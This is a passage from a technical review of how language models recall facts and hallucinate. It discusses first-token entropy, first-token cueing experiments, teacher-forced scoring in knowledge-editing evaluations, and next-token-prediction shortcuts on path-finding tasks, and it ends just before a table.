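In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied longer texts using RAGTruth, a collection of responses that models wrote from supplied documents. Annotators had marked the hallucinated spans, which contradict the documents or have no basis in them. For four open chat models, Snel and Oh compared the entropy at each position of a hallucinated span with the entropy of all the unmarked tokens. The AUROC, here the probability that a hallucinated token has higher entropy than an unmarked one, was close to 0.8 for the first token of a span and only slightly above 0.5 for later ones. Within individual responses, the result for the first token varied a lot.

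A model seems to continue a false statement as confidently as if it were true, since entropy gives almost no warning once the statement is under way. It's less clear that the model is unsure when it starts to make something up, because position alone could produce both numbers even if hallucination had no effect on entropy. Suppose 40% of ordinary tokens begin a word or phrase and have high entropy, and the other 60% continue one and have low entropy. If the first token of a hallucinated span always begins a phrase, it has higher entropy than the 60% and ties with the 40%, which gives an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Later tokens in the span, which is typically six or eight tokens long, would contain the usual mix of beginnings and continuations and score 0.5.

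Snel and Oh checked whether ordinary tokens show the same pattern, but they counted positions from the start of the response rather than from the start of a name or phrase. A better control would compare the first tokens of false names with the first tokens of correct ones.

### Wrong answers that begin with the right token

If later tokens have low entropy whether or not the answer is true, a model can start correctly and then confidently go wrong. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* measures how often this happens. The study tested each of 18 Qwen and Llama models (nine base and nine instruction-tuned, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters) on 3,000 short questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches.

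For each question, the study adds up the probability that the model gives to every accepted way of starting the right answer:

$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid q)$$

S is the set of first tokens of the accepted names. The datasets usually list 5 to 20 names per question, and the study adds variants with different capitalisation and with or without a leading space. This typically gives 12 to 20 distinct first tokens. In one example, where the answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, the model gave "Saint" a probability of 24%, "C" 13% and "St" 12%, about 50% in total, but it wrote "Mos", which had 31%.

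In the study, an error counts as a commitment failure if this sum is at least 0.2. Among the instruction-tuned models, commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest models, 41% in Qwen2.5-72B and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. The threshold is arbitrary. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share is 54% with a threshold of 0.1 and 37% with 0.4, but the share increases with model size at every threshold tested.

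In about a fifth of these failures, the model begins with a token outside the set, as with "Mos". Splitting probability among several names, as in the cathedral example, matters less in larger chat models. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, a single token typically held about 98% of the right answer's probability in such failures. The failures differed from correct answers mainly in the right answer's total probability, which averaged about 26% in the failures and 79% in correct answers that also passed the threshold.

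In the other four-fifths, the model starts with an accepted first token and goes wrong afterwards. For instance, it writes "Adam Levine" when the right answer is Adam Smith. According to the study's counts, these multi-token divergences make up 12% to 37% of the instruction-tuned models' errors, and the largest models have the highest shares. Scoring by the first token alone would mark them all as correct, which would raise Llama-3.1-70B's measured accuracy from 45% to about 65%.

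The study's subtitle describes models as failing "despite knowing the answer", which is hard to justify for these cases. The sum counts the whole probability of " Adam" toward Adam Smith, even if the model is about to write " Levine". The study proves a limit on how far the sum can be from the model's belief in the right answer, but the limit loosens as competing answers become more likely to begin with the same tokens. Adam Levine always begins with " Adam", so here the limit allows any difference. An appendix includes the caveat that the sum cannot distinguish the two situations.

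### Low entropy before a wrong turn

The study sorts the divergences by their second token. In Type A, the first two tokens still match the start of an accepted name, and the answer goes wrong later. The study's example is "George Washington Carver" where the answer is George Washington. In Type B, the second token already fits no accepted name, as in "Adam Lambert" for Adam Smith. For each type it reports the average entropy of the model's prediction for the second token:

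| Model | Share of Type A | Second-token entropy, Type A | Second-token entropy, Type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, instruction-tuned | 44% | 0.45 | 3.19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 77% | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 74% | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 59% | 0.61 | 2.36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 83% | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 59% | 0.67 | 2.07 |

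Entropy is lower in Type A than in Type B for every model, and much lower in the large instruction-tuned models than in base models of the same size. An entropy of 0.05 to 0.10 means that the most probable second token has an average probability of at least 93%, or 90% if entropy is measured in nats instead of bits. The study concludes that large chat models commit to wrong phrases with almost no uncertainty left.

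The Type A figures do not quite show this, because the second token is still right. After "George", " Washington" is correct for both the president and the scientist. The mistake comes at " Carver", where the study does not report the entropy. Type B is better evidence because the second token is itself the mistake, such as " Lambert" when the answer is Smith. In the two largest chat models, the entropy of that token is 0.43 and 0.59, so the wrong token has an average probability of at least 55%, whether entropy is measured in bits or nats.

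Large chat models can therefore go wrong with little entropy after a correct first token, like the quiz model that always writes " Smith". The small models fail differently, because their Type B entropies are between 2 and 3. They spread probability over many continuations after the first token, so that token determines very little of the rest of the answer.

### How many of these errors are real

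The study counts an answer as wrong if it contains no accepted name as a substring. Two of its Type A examples, "George Washington Carver" for George Washington and "New York Times" for New York, would therefore count as correct. The real Type A cases must begin like an accepted name without containing a complete one. Some will be genuine errors, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio" for Leonardo da Vinci. Others may be right answers in a form missing from the list, such as "Martin Luther King" where the list has only "Martin Luther King Jr." A model that knows the answer would write this shorter form with very low entropy, and larger models would do so more often, so misgraded answers could account for part of the Type A pattern.

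The accuracy figures also suggest strict grading. Llama-3.1-70B got 45% in this study. Sok and colleagues, who used another language model to judge the answers, measured 54% for the same model on NQ-Open and 91% on TriviaQA, though with a different prompt. They also found that only 7.4% of errors began with the gold first token, on average over their 16 models, compared with 12% to 37% in this study. Part of the difference arises because Sok and colleagues counted only the first token of the main gold answer, while this study accepted the start of any listed name. Still, the higher range probably overestimates how often models start correctly and then give a truly wrong answer.

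Very short first tokens also inflate the count. Sok and colleagues found that between 20% and 31% of gold answers in their English question sets begin with a single-character token, depending on the tokenizer. A first token of "C" counts towards Saint Basil's Cathedral, even though it barely identifies the building. "The" causes the same problem if any accepted name starts with it, and it is a common first token from the smallest Qwen chat models. Repeating the count with only longer first tokens, or only those that few answers share, would show how much of the effect remains.

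The answers in the study were also only one to three tokens long, so it provides little evidence about what happens after the second token. In longer responses, uncertainty can rise more than once. In one sentence from the study, it peaks at the token that determines the country, Britain, and again later at the token that determines the person's name. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen chat model also answered 500 questions in full sentences. Average entropy again peaked where the answer began, but that token had the highest entropy in only 20% of individual responses.

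## Greedy continuation accuracy: supplying the correct first token and letting the model finish

A model can be sure how to continue after the first answer token and still be wrong. A more direct test is to supply the correct first token and see whether the model finishes the answer. Sok and colleagues ran this test on a large scale and call it First-Token Cueing, after experiments on people who have a word on the tip of their tongue and can often produce it once they hear its first sound. It has four steps:

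1. Split the gold answer into tokens with the model's own tokenizer.
2. Append the first of these tokens to the prompt, at the point where the model's reply begins.
3. Let the model continue greedily, here for up to 50 tokens.
4. Grade the supplied token and the continuation together as one answer.

The share of correct answers over all questions is the greedy continuation accuracy.

For comparison, the same model answers each question without the supplied token. Both prompts include five worked examples and an instruction to give only the exact answer. The supplied token always comes from the main gold answer, and the other accepted names are used only for grading.

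### Why the cue is a whole token

Supplying the first letter of the answer instead of the first token can lower accuracy, even though it keeps the hint the same length for every question. When Sok and colleagues supplied the letter as a token of its own, the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B fell by between 7 and 13 points on the three English question sets. In one case the answer changed from George Carlin to Gore Vidal. The tokenizer normally splits off the "G" of "Gore" but not the "G" of "George", so a separate "G" is a sign to the model that the name is not George.

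*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect, known as the partial token problem. In its simplest example, the text ends in "natural language processin" and Llama 3.2 1B gives "g" a probability of only 0.002, because "processing" is normally a single token. In some languages, even complete words can cause the problem. Between 14% and 25% of word boundaries in Chinese text fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer, so a cue of one Chinese word would often be as misleading as the lone "G".

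Cutting the cue with the model's own tokenizer avoids this, but it also gives the cue more information than its letters alone carry. When the gold answer begins with the token "G", the model can largely rule out answers that begin with "George", because those would normally start with a different token.

Sok and colleagues also let the model choose any first token that begins with the correct letter, which gives it only the letter without misleading it. Llama-3.1 8B then matched an accepted answer exactly on 60.5% of the English questions, compared with 50.0% with no help and 64.9% with the gold first token. The first letter alone gives about 70% of the improvement that the gold first token gives.

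### One-token answers, stopping and grading

If the gold answer is a single token, the cue reveals the whole answer. The main results therefore exclude these questions, which make up roughly a tenth of those in English.

Even the largest models score no higher than 93% on the excluded questions, and the full range is 86% to 93%, although the reply already contains the complete answer. One reason is that the models sometimes keep writing, as when "Colorado" becomes "Colorado River". A model that knew every answer might therefore still score below 100% on longer answers, because it must stop in the right place there too.

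Grading could bias the results in the other direction, because the grader, a language model called gpt-oss-120b, might favour any response that begins with the gold token. To check this, one of the researchers labelled 200 responses from Llama-3.1 8B in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese, half of them with the cue. The grader's verdicts matched 93% of the labels. In 13 of the 14 mismatches, the grader had rejected a correct response, and nine of those 13 responses had the cue. So the grader seems, if anything, to understate the benefit of the cue. From the labels, Sok and colleagues estimate an average gain of 23 points across the four languages, with an uncertainty range of 12 to 30, compared with 20 points from the grader's verdicts. The check covered one model and left out Spanish, Russian and Arabic.

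### Results on English questions

Sok and colleagues tested 16 open chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The English questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Supplying the correct first token raised every model's accuracy on every set. The table gives accuracy without and with that token for some of the models, on answers of at least two tokens. The last two columns combine the three sets.

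| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | WebQuestions | Errors corrected | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 6.7 → 29.0% | 3.3 → 13.9% | 9.9 → 25.2% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 16.8 → 46.9% | 9.0 → 23.6% | 18.9 → 38.3% | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 63.3 → 81.6% | 33.0 → 56.1% | 39.8 → 56.5% | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 77.0 → 89.2% | 40.0 → 59.0% | 45.5 → 58.2% | 46.3% | 5.5% |
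| Llama-3.1 70B | 90.9 → 94.9% | 53.9 → 70.0% | 52.6 → 64.2% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 83.2 → 91.6% | 44.6 → 60.4% | 50.3 → 63.2% | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Over all three sets, the greedy continuation accuracy of Llama-3.1 70B is about 84%, but the model answers 75% of these questions correctly without being given the first token. On the questions it gets wrong by itself, supplying the correct first token leads to a correct answer only 47% of the time. The 47% figure is a better measure of how far the first token determines the rest, because the 84% includes questions the model would have answered correctly anyway.

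The cue can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. This should only happen when the model would have begun with a different token, because otherwise the cue changes nothing. For example, a model might correctly answer "Mark Twain" where the main gold answer is "Samuel Clemens", but write "Samuel Johnson" when given "Samuel". The smallest Gemma model loses more than a third of its few correct answers, but every model gains far more correct answers than it loses. For Llama-3.1 70B, the cue corrects 3.7 errors for each one it introduces.

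The cue works best when the gold token was already among the model's leading candidates. Sok and colleagues ranked the gold first token among all the tokens the model could have written first. These are averages over the 16 models:

| Rank of the gold first token | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
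| Below 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

In the top row, the model had already begun with the gold token, so the cue should have no effect. The 5.5% is presumably noise from small differences between runs or in the judge's verdicts. More surprisingly, the model completed almost a third of the answers in the bottom row correctly once it was given the gold token, even though it had ranked that token behind more than a thousand others.

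### Do the corrected errors show knowledge?

Supplying the correct first token corrects between 40% and 50% of errors in every model except the three weakest. Larger models make fewer errors, but the share corrected this way hardly changes. Sok and colleagues see this as a sign that many errors are failures of recall rather than gaps in knowledge.

They take this distinction from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95% to 98% of the facts in the benchmark. Unless the models reason before answering, they still fail to recall 25% to 33% of the facts when asked about them in several different ways.

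A steady share of corrected errors is fairly weak evidence for this view. A larger model's errors are on harder questions, but it may also be better at guessing an answer from its first few letters, and these effects could roughly cancel. A comparison with sampled reasoning is more convincing. Sok and colleagues had two Llama models reason about each question 16 times without the cue, then split the original errors by whether any attempt was right. For the 70B model, the cue corrected 61% of the errors on questions that at least one attempt got right and 34% of the others. For the 8B model, the figures were 60% and 27%.

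Supplying the correct first token helps more on questions the model can answer without it. But it also lets the model answer many questions it never got right in 16 attempts, and there the model may be guessing from the token. To separate knowledge from guessing, Sok and colleagues ran further experiments with wrong first tokens and with first tokens swapped between questions.

### Random first tokens

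Sok and colleagues tested whether supplying any first token would help, for instance by making the model answer directly instead of starting with filler words. When they replaced the gold first token with one drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, accuracy fell for every model on every set, by 22.7 points on average. A generic opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B by less than one point on each set. The gain from supplying the gold first token must therefore come from that particular token.

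Most random tokens could not begin a sensible answer, since they may be word fragments, pieces of code or characters from other scripts. Using them as a control rules out the possibility that any token would help, but it does not test whether a sensible wrong token would.

The random-token results also suggest how strongly the first token constrains the rest of the answer. After a random token, Llama-3.1 70B still answered 41% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, down from 91%, and the 8B model answered 53%, down from 77%. In these cases the models apparently ignored the random token. A first token that makes no sense may be easier to ignore than one that begins a real name, so a model may recover less often from " David" when the answer is Adam Smith.

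### How many gold tokens an error needs

If one gold token is not enough, two or three may be. For each original error, Sok and colleagues supplied longer and longer beginnings of the gold answer and recorded the shortest one that led to a correct reply:

$$k^* = \min\{\,k : \text{the reply is correct when it begins with the first } k \text{ gold tokens}\,\}$$

For Llama-3.1 70B, on answers of at least two tokens, supplying the first gold token is enough to fix about 47% of errors (k* = 1). For about 19%, no prefix works, not even the complete gold answer. The remaining third or so need at least two gold tokens. Errors with k* = 1 are the largest single group in 13 of the 16 models, even among answers of five or more tokens. The exceptions are the three weakest models, which often produce a long answer only when given all of it.

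Sok and colleagues conclude that the failure lies mainly at the first token. The method is somewhat biased toward that conclusion because it supplies the first token before any other. If either " Adam" or " Smith" would have been enough to identify the economist, the identification is attributed to " Adam", as it is when entropies are read from left to right. A fairer comparison would also supply the later tokens without the first, for instance by telling the model that the surname is Smith.

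Some errors remain no matter how much of the correct answer is supplied. Either the model continues the answer into something else, as with "Colorado River", or the judge rejects a response it should accept. Missing knowledge of the answer cannot explain these errors, because the reply contains the whole answer. They make up a larger share of errors in the biggest model of each family than in the smallest, rising from 8% to 19% in the Llama models. This is possibly because a strong model's remaining errors include more questions with a doubtful gold answer or an incomplete list of accepted names.

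### Right starts that the model chose itself

When given the correct first token, Llama-3.1 70B still failed on 53% of the 3,058 questions it had originally answered incorrectly. This fits with the finding in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* that many errors start correctly and then diverge. That study counted 610 such cases among 1,659 errors by the same model, or 37%. It used a smaller set of questions and different rules for grading and for what counts as a correct start.

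The two figures also describe different events. The first covers errors where the model chose the correct first token itself, and the second covers errors that remain after the model is given that token. Supplying the token doesn't change an answer that already began with it, so with the same questions and grading, the first group would be part of the second. Most of the second group would be cases where the model would otherwise have started differently and still went wrong after being given the correct token.

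Ruscio and Thompson, in the other 2026 paper called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, report figures for both events on the same questions. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from PopQA, which covers people and things from famous to obscure. When a model was about to begin with the wrong token, they edited its state after the last layer so that the gold first token scored at a level typical of the model's correct answers. No later step uses that state, so the edit can only change which token comes first. After that, the model is in the same position as after First-Token Cueing.

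The edit produced the gold first token in 83% to 93% of these failures, depending on the model, but the full answer was right in only 31% to 38%. So at most 35% to 45% of the replies that began correctly after the edit were right in full. This is a little lower than the 41% to 49% that Sok and colleagues found in models of at least 3 billion parameters, even though Ruscio and Thompson included one-token answers. The obscure facts in PopQA may explain the difference.

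When the models chose the gold first token without any edit, they finished the answer correctly 76% to 88% of the time. The token is equally informative with or without the edit, so the gap must come mainly from differences between the questions. A model tends to choose the right first token on questions it can already answer, so it can usually produce the rest as well.

A study that follows the first-token convention keeps only questions where the model predicts the right first token. These are mostly questions the model answers correctly in full, but with these models and questions, 12% to 24% of the full answers would still be wrong.

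Similar accuracy figures can hide answers that start with the gold token and end wrong. Llama-3.1 8B began with the gold first token on 28.4% of the questions and gave a correct full answer on 28.0%, but these were not all the same questions. Eighteen answers began with the gold token and ended wrong, while 16 correct answers began with another token because they used a different accepted name. The 18 wrong answers are 5% of the model's errors, and the other seven models have similar shares. These shares are closer to the 7.4% that Sok and colleagues found than to the 37% for Llama-3.1 70B.

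### What a first token carries in different tokenizers and languages

The first token of an English gold answer averages 3.8 characters with the Gemma tokenizer, 3.2 with Llama's and 3.1 with Qwen's. Longer first tokens help more. For Qwen-2.5 72B, exact matches rose by 8 points when the first token had one character, 10 when it had two, 13 when it had three and 17 when it had four or more. These figures appear to include one-token answers, so part of the increase may come from supplied tokens that were already the whole answer.

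Supplying the first token helps less with longer answers. On English questions of all lengths, it raised accuracy by 12 to 70 points for one-token answers, depending on the model, but by only 2 to 12 points for answers of five or more tokens. One token is a smaller part of a long answer, and the model has more chances to make a mistake after it.

Both effects matter in other languages, where first tokens are often shorter and answers take more tokens. Sok and colleagues tested seven languages from MKQA, a set of real Google searches translated into many languages. The cue raised every model's accuracy in every language, but by very different amounts. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the three tokenizers, and the last two are averages over the 16 models for answers of at least two tokens.

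| Language | First tokens with one character | Tokens per answer | Accuracy without the cue | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35% | 4.0 | 28% | 22 |
| Spanish | 37% | 4.3 | 23% | 21 |
| Russian | 70% | 5.9 | 19% | 8 |
| Chinese | 75% | 5.3 | 18% | 12 |
| Japanese | 60% | 5.9 | 17% | 12 |
| Korean | 83% | 5.4 | 14% | 11 |
| Arabic | 50% | 5.5 | 13% | 8 |

Russian and Arabic have the smallest gains. Arabic's small gain is less surprising, because gains tend to be larger in languages where the models do well without help, and the models know the fewest answers in Arabic. Russian is the exception to that pattern. Its first tokens are often a single letter, and with only 33 letters in the alphabet, each supplies at most about 5 bits of information, ignoring capitals. Chinese and Korean first tokens are even more likely to be a single character, but those writing systems have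 thousands of characters, so each one narrows down the answer much more.

The gain from supplying the correct first token may depend heavily on the tokenizer. Two models of similar size, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B, both answer about 19% of the Russian questions correctly without that token. Supplying it raises Llama's accuracy by 15.7 points and Qwen's by only 6.0. The first token is a single character for 56% of Russian answers with Llama's tokenizer and 88% with Qwen's. The models also differ in their training, so the tokenizer may not account for the whole gap. Still, low greedy continuation accuracy in Russian is not necessarily evidence of less knowledge, because the supplied token may be a single letter.

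## Scoring each token with the correct earlier tokens supplied

First-Token Cueing supplies one gold token and lets the model write the rest. Teacher forcing supplies all the earlier gold tokens at every step. For an answer with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the teacher-forced token accuracy is the share of tokens that the model ranks first, given the question and the gold tokens before that point:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,t_j = \arg\max_v P(v \mid q, t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})\Big]$$

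The bracket counts as 1 if the model's top token is the gold one and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model is asked who wrote *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, and the gold answer, "John Maynard Keynes", has one token per name. The model's top first token is " Milton". Teacher forcing replaces it with " John", and the model predicts " Maynard". Given " John Maynard", it predicts " Keynes". The teacher-forced score is 2/3. In free generation, the model writes "Milton Friedman" and scores 0. Greedy continuation accuracy counts the question as correct, because the model completes the name when given " John".

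If answers must match the gold tokens exactly, one teacher-forced run is enough to work out all three scores. When every token is right under teacher forcing, greedy free generation writes the same answer, because the supplied tokens are the ones the model would have written anyway. When every token after the first is right, the greedy continuation is right. Teacher-forced accuracy can therefore exceed exact-match accuracy only through the partial credit it gives to answers with some wrong tokens. (To check that the model also stops in the right place, the end marker has to count as a token.)

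### Knowledge edits under teacher forcing and free generation

This partial credit matters a lot in research on knowledge editing, which changes a model's answer to a particular question without retraining the model. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested editing methods on real trivia questions that the models had answered incorrectly. The edits scored 96% on average over three models with the usual teacher-forced evaluation, but 39% under more realistic conditions.

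Four things changed between those two figures, so teacher forcing does not account for the whole drop. To isolate its effect, Yang and colleagues edited Llama-3 8B on 3,000 questions and compared teacher forcing with free generation, keeping everything else the same. They cut both outputs at the length of the gold answer and scored the share of matching tokens. They ran the comparison once with the bare question used for the edit and once with task instructions before the question.

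| Editing method | Bare question | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 → 100.0% | 93.7 → 80.0% |
| ROME | 98.5 → 96.7% | 93.0 → 85.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.5 → 92.9% | 90.7 → 78.6% |
| WISE | 90.8 → 76.5% | 83.8 → 59.2% |
| GRACE | 99.8 → 99.6% | 41.2 → 3.6% |

FT-M fine-tunes the model on the new answer. ROME and MEMIT rewrite MLP weights in layers that seem to store facts about the subject, and WISE and GRACE store the edits in added memory. When nearly every token is right, as with FT-M on the bare question, the two evaluations must give nearly the same score. The scores differ more when the edit works less well, and with instructions the gap averages 19 points.

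Teacher forcing also doesn't test whether the model stops after the answer. In another comparison, Yang and colleagues used free generation in both conditions, had a language model judge the answers, and changed only where the output ended. With the bare question, FT-M scored 100% when they cut the output at the gold length and 20% when the model had to stop on its own. ROME's score fell from 95% to 48%. One edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" correctly and then kept repeating it. A large part of the drop from 96% to 39% therefore probably comes from text after a correct answer rather than from errors in the answer itself.

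*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports both kinds of score after a long series of edits to Llama-3.1 8B. On one set of facts, AlphaEdit scored 91% and the paper's own method 94% with teacher forcing, but with free generation they scored 60% and 83%. A few very weak methods scored slightly higher with free generation than with teacher forcing. Exact matching would not allow this, and it probably happened because the study's string matching accepts an answer anywhere in the output.

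### How easy later tokens raise the average

GRACE scored 41% with instructions, even though almost none of its output matched when the model wrote freely. Later tokens that are easy to predict could explain this gap. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Massachusetts", after which a model is likely to write "Institute of Technology" whatever the question. If the full name has four tokens, a model that gets the first token of someone's workplace wrong can still score 75% by getting the other three right.

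The inflation grows with the length of the answer. Suppose a model always gets the first token wrong and gets 60% of the later ones right. Its teacher-forced accuracy is 30% on two-token answers, 40% on three-token answers and 48% on five-token answers, although it never produces a correct answer by itself.

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama-3 8B chat model 2,000 questions. Another model judged that about two-thirds of the answers did not agree with the gold answers. On those questions, the chat model never got every token of an answer right, but it predicted 37.6% of tokens correctly when given the correct earlier tokens (teacher forcing). Some of the correct predictions may be for first tokens that the model guessed from the type of question.

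On the questions the model knew, its teacher-forced accuracy was only 40.6%. It matched the complete gold string on 0.5% of them, probably because a chat model tends to answer in a sentence or use another form of the name. Teacher-forced accuracy therefore barely distinguished known facts from unknown ones.

Teacher-forced accuracy was also a poor detector of damage to other knowledge. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits with MEMIT, weakening the term that protects unrelated facts by up to a factor of 10,000. Across that range, teacher-forced accuracy on unrelated questions stayed between 39% and 43%, while the share of those questions for which the edits left the model's most probable next token unchanged fell from 83% to 29%.

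Liu and colleagues recommend measures of this second kind, which compare the model's predictions at the end of the question before and after editing. These measures avoid easy later tokens by ignoring all later tokens, so they return to scoring only the first token. Another option is to report both the accuracy of the first token and the share of answers whose later tokens are all correct under teacher forcing. The second number is the greedy continuation accuracy under exact matching, and averaging over positions cannot inflate it.

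### When a correct token makes the remaining ones worse

Supplying a gold token usually helps, but it can also disrupt a prediction that was already right. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found this in masked diffusion models, which do not write from left to right. Such a model starts with a mask at every answer position. At each step, it predicts all the masked tokens at once, fills in one or more of them, often those it is most confident about, and runs again on the partly filled answer. Attention works in both directions, so the question positions can also use information from the answer.

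Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to masked diffusion models by optimising each edit with the whole answer masked. For example, to change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", the edit has to make the model predict both "Inter" and "Miami" from the question and two masks. They then compared two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, with left-to-right models of similar size on 200 facts per answer length. The table gives the share of edits that succeeded when the model wrote the answer itself.

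| Tokens in the new answer | Llama-3 8B | LLaDA 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Dream 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

To find out why long answers failed, Park and Jo selected the edits where LLaDA predicted every token correctly when the whole answer was masked. They then revealed the first gold token and checked whether LLaDA still predicted the others correctly. It got at least one remaining token wrong for 33.1% of two-token answers, 35.1% of three-token answers and 53.4% of four-token answers. Since the revealed token was correct, an earlier mistake by the model cannot explain these errors.

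Four-token answers have three remaining tokens that could go wrong instead of one, so their higher rate does not mean that each token was more likely to be wrong. If errors were independent, the rates would correspond to about 33%, 19% and 22% per remaining token.

LLaDA can therefore predict a later token correctly from the question and still get it wrong once the first token is in place, because it computes the later token again from a changed input. "Inter" may make "Milan" a strong competitor to "Miami", though the error rates alone do not establish this.

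There are two reasons not to expect the same fragility in left-to-right models. First, revealing an answer token in LLaDA can change the states at the question's positions, including the subject's last token, where the edit acts. In a left-to-right model, those states cannot depend on the answer, and later positions can still attend to them. Second, MEMIT normally optimises each answer token with the correct earlier tokens in place, while the edits to LLaDA had never included a partly filled answer. When Park and Jo included such answers, success on four-token answers rose from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream. Most of the failure therefore came from how they had made the edits, so it is weak evidence about facts that a model learned in ordinary training.

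### Teacher forcing during training

Language models also learn by teacher forcing, where the training text supplies the earlier tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that this can make later tokens so easy to predict that the model never learns to predict the early token on which the answer depends.

Their example is a path-finding task. Several separate paths, or arms, lead away from a start node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the start and the goal, and the model must write the path between them. Suppose the arms are 7–3–9–4 and 7–1–8–2, and the goal is 2. The correct path is 7–1–8–2. The hard step is choosing 1 rather than 3, which requires working back from the goal. After that, the model only has to look up which node follows 1 and which follows 8, without using the goal.

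Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. A model learns the shortcut early in training, and after that, only the first choice can train it to work backwards. If each of l backward steps could be any of C operations, there are C^l combinations to search, and a combination with one wrong step gets no more reward than one with every step wrong.

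The experiments fit this account. After training on 200,000 examples, GPT-2 Large found the correct path in 48.9% of graphs with two arms, 19.4% with five and 10.3% with ten, about what it would get by picking an arm at random. When given a random first node, it followed that arm to the end almost every time. With five arms of four nodes each, its teacher-forced accuracy would be about 80%, since it gets the first node right a fifth of the time and the other three nearly always. Its greedy continuation accuracy would be close to 100%, so both measures would be high even though the model has learned nothing about choosing the right arm.

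Training the model to write the path backwards, which removes the hard choice, raised accuracy to more than 99%. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the earlier answer tokens with dummy tokens so the model can't use the shortcut. GPT-2 Large then solved 99% of the five-arm graphs but none with twenty arms, and smaller models mostly failed. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that this method did not work consistently.

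A later paper, *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), narrows the claim. It kept teacher forcing but inserted a later part of the path before the hard choice in some training examples. Accuracy on short paths rose from chance to 100%, even when the model wrote the path in the ordinary way. On longer paths with two arms, accuracy stayed near 50%, although one version reached 91% when the model first wrote an intermediate goal. The problem thus depends on what the supplied tokens reveal, and reordering the training text can be enough to avoid it.

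The experiments closest to factual recall are in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025). In the original task, each prompt describes a new graph. In these experiments, the model instead memorised the connections of one fixed graph in its weights, as it would memorise facts, and then had to find paths to goals it had not been trained to reach. It succeeded on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, with accuracy as high as 100%. It could learn the hard first choice even with no training on the rest of the path.

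Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings, which became similar for nodes on the same path. The model could then pick the first node by comparing candidates with the goal, without retracing every step. When they froze the embeddings, the model failed.

These are still symbolic tasks, and Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether their result extends to ordinary text. Recalling who wrote a book also seems to require much less than a ten-step search, so there is little reason to expect teacher forcing to keep a model from learning " Adam".

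A weaker version of the argument may still apply to the later tokens of a fact. If " Smith" nearly always follows " Adam" in the training text, the model can predict " Smith" from " Adam" alone, and training does little to connect *The Wealth of Nations* with " Smith" directly. If " Adam" begins many different names, predicting the surname from " Adam" alone leaves a large error, which the model can reduce only by using the rest of the context.

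## Telling string completion from further recall by changing the question or the first token

If a model predicts " Smith" from " Adam" alone, it should still write " Smith" when the question changes. A behavioural test can keep the first answer token, remove or swap the question, and compare the continuations. If the continuation stays the same, as "ardo" should after "Leon", the string is enough to produce it. If " Smith" changes to " Levine" when the new question asks for the lead singer of Maroon 5, the question still affects the continuation, so I(R;Q|F) is above zero for that token.

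Removing the question is easier than replacing it, but it leaves an unusual prompt such as "Answer: Adam", which could continue with " and Eve". Replacing the question with another keeps the prompt normal. This works best when the gold answers to both questions begin with the same token, because that token then has a correct continuation for each question.

The two questions should also be about similar things, because the topic alone could decide between " Smith" and " Levine". A stricter pair would be "Who wrote *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*?" and "Who wrote *Principles of Political Economy*?", with " John" supplied for both. John Maynard Keynes and John Stuart Mill were both British economists, so the topic does little to distinguish them.

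Like conditional entropy, this test can rule out pure string completion but can't separate early retrieval from further recall.

### What to expect from different kinds of answers

Most of the examples in this table are illustrations of what the test should show. Only the date row has direct measurements behind it.

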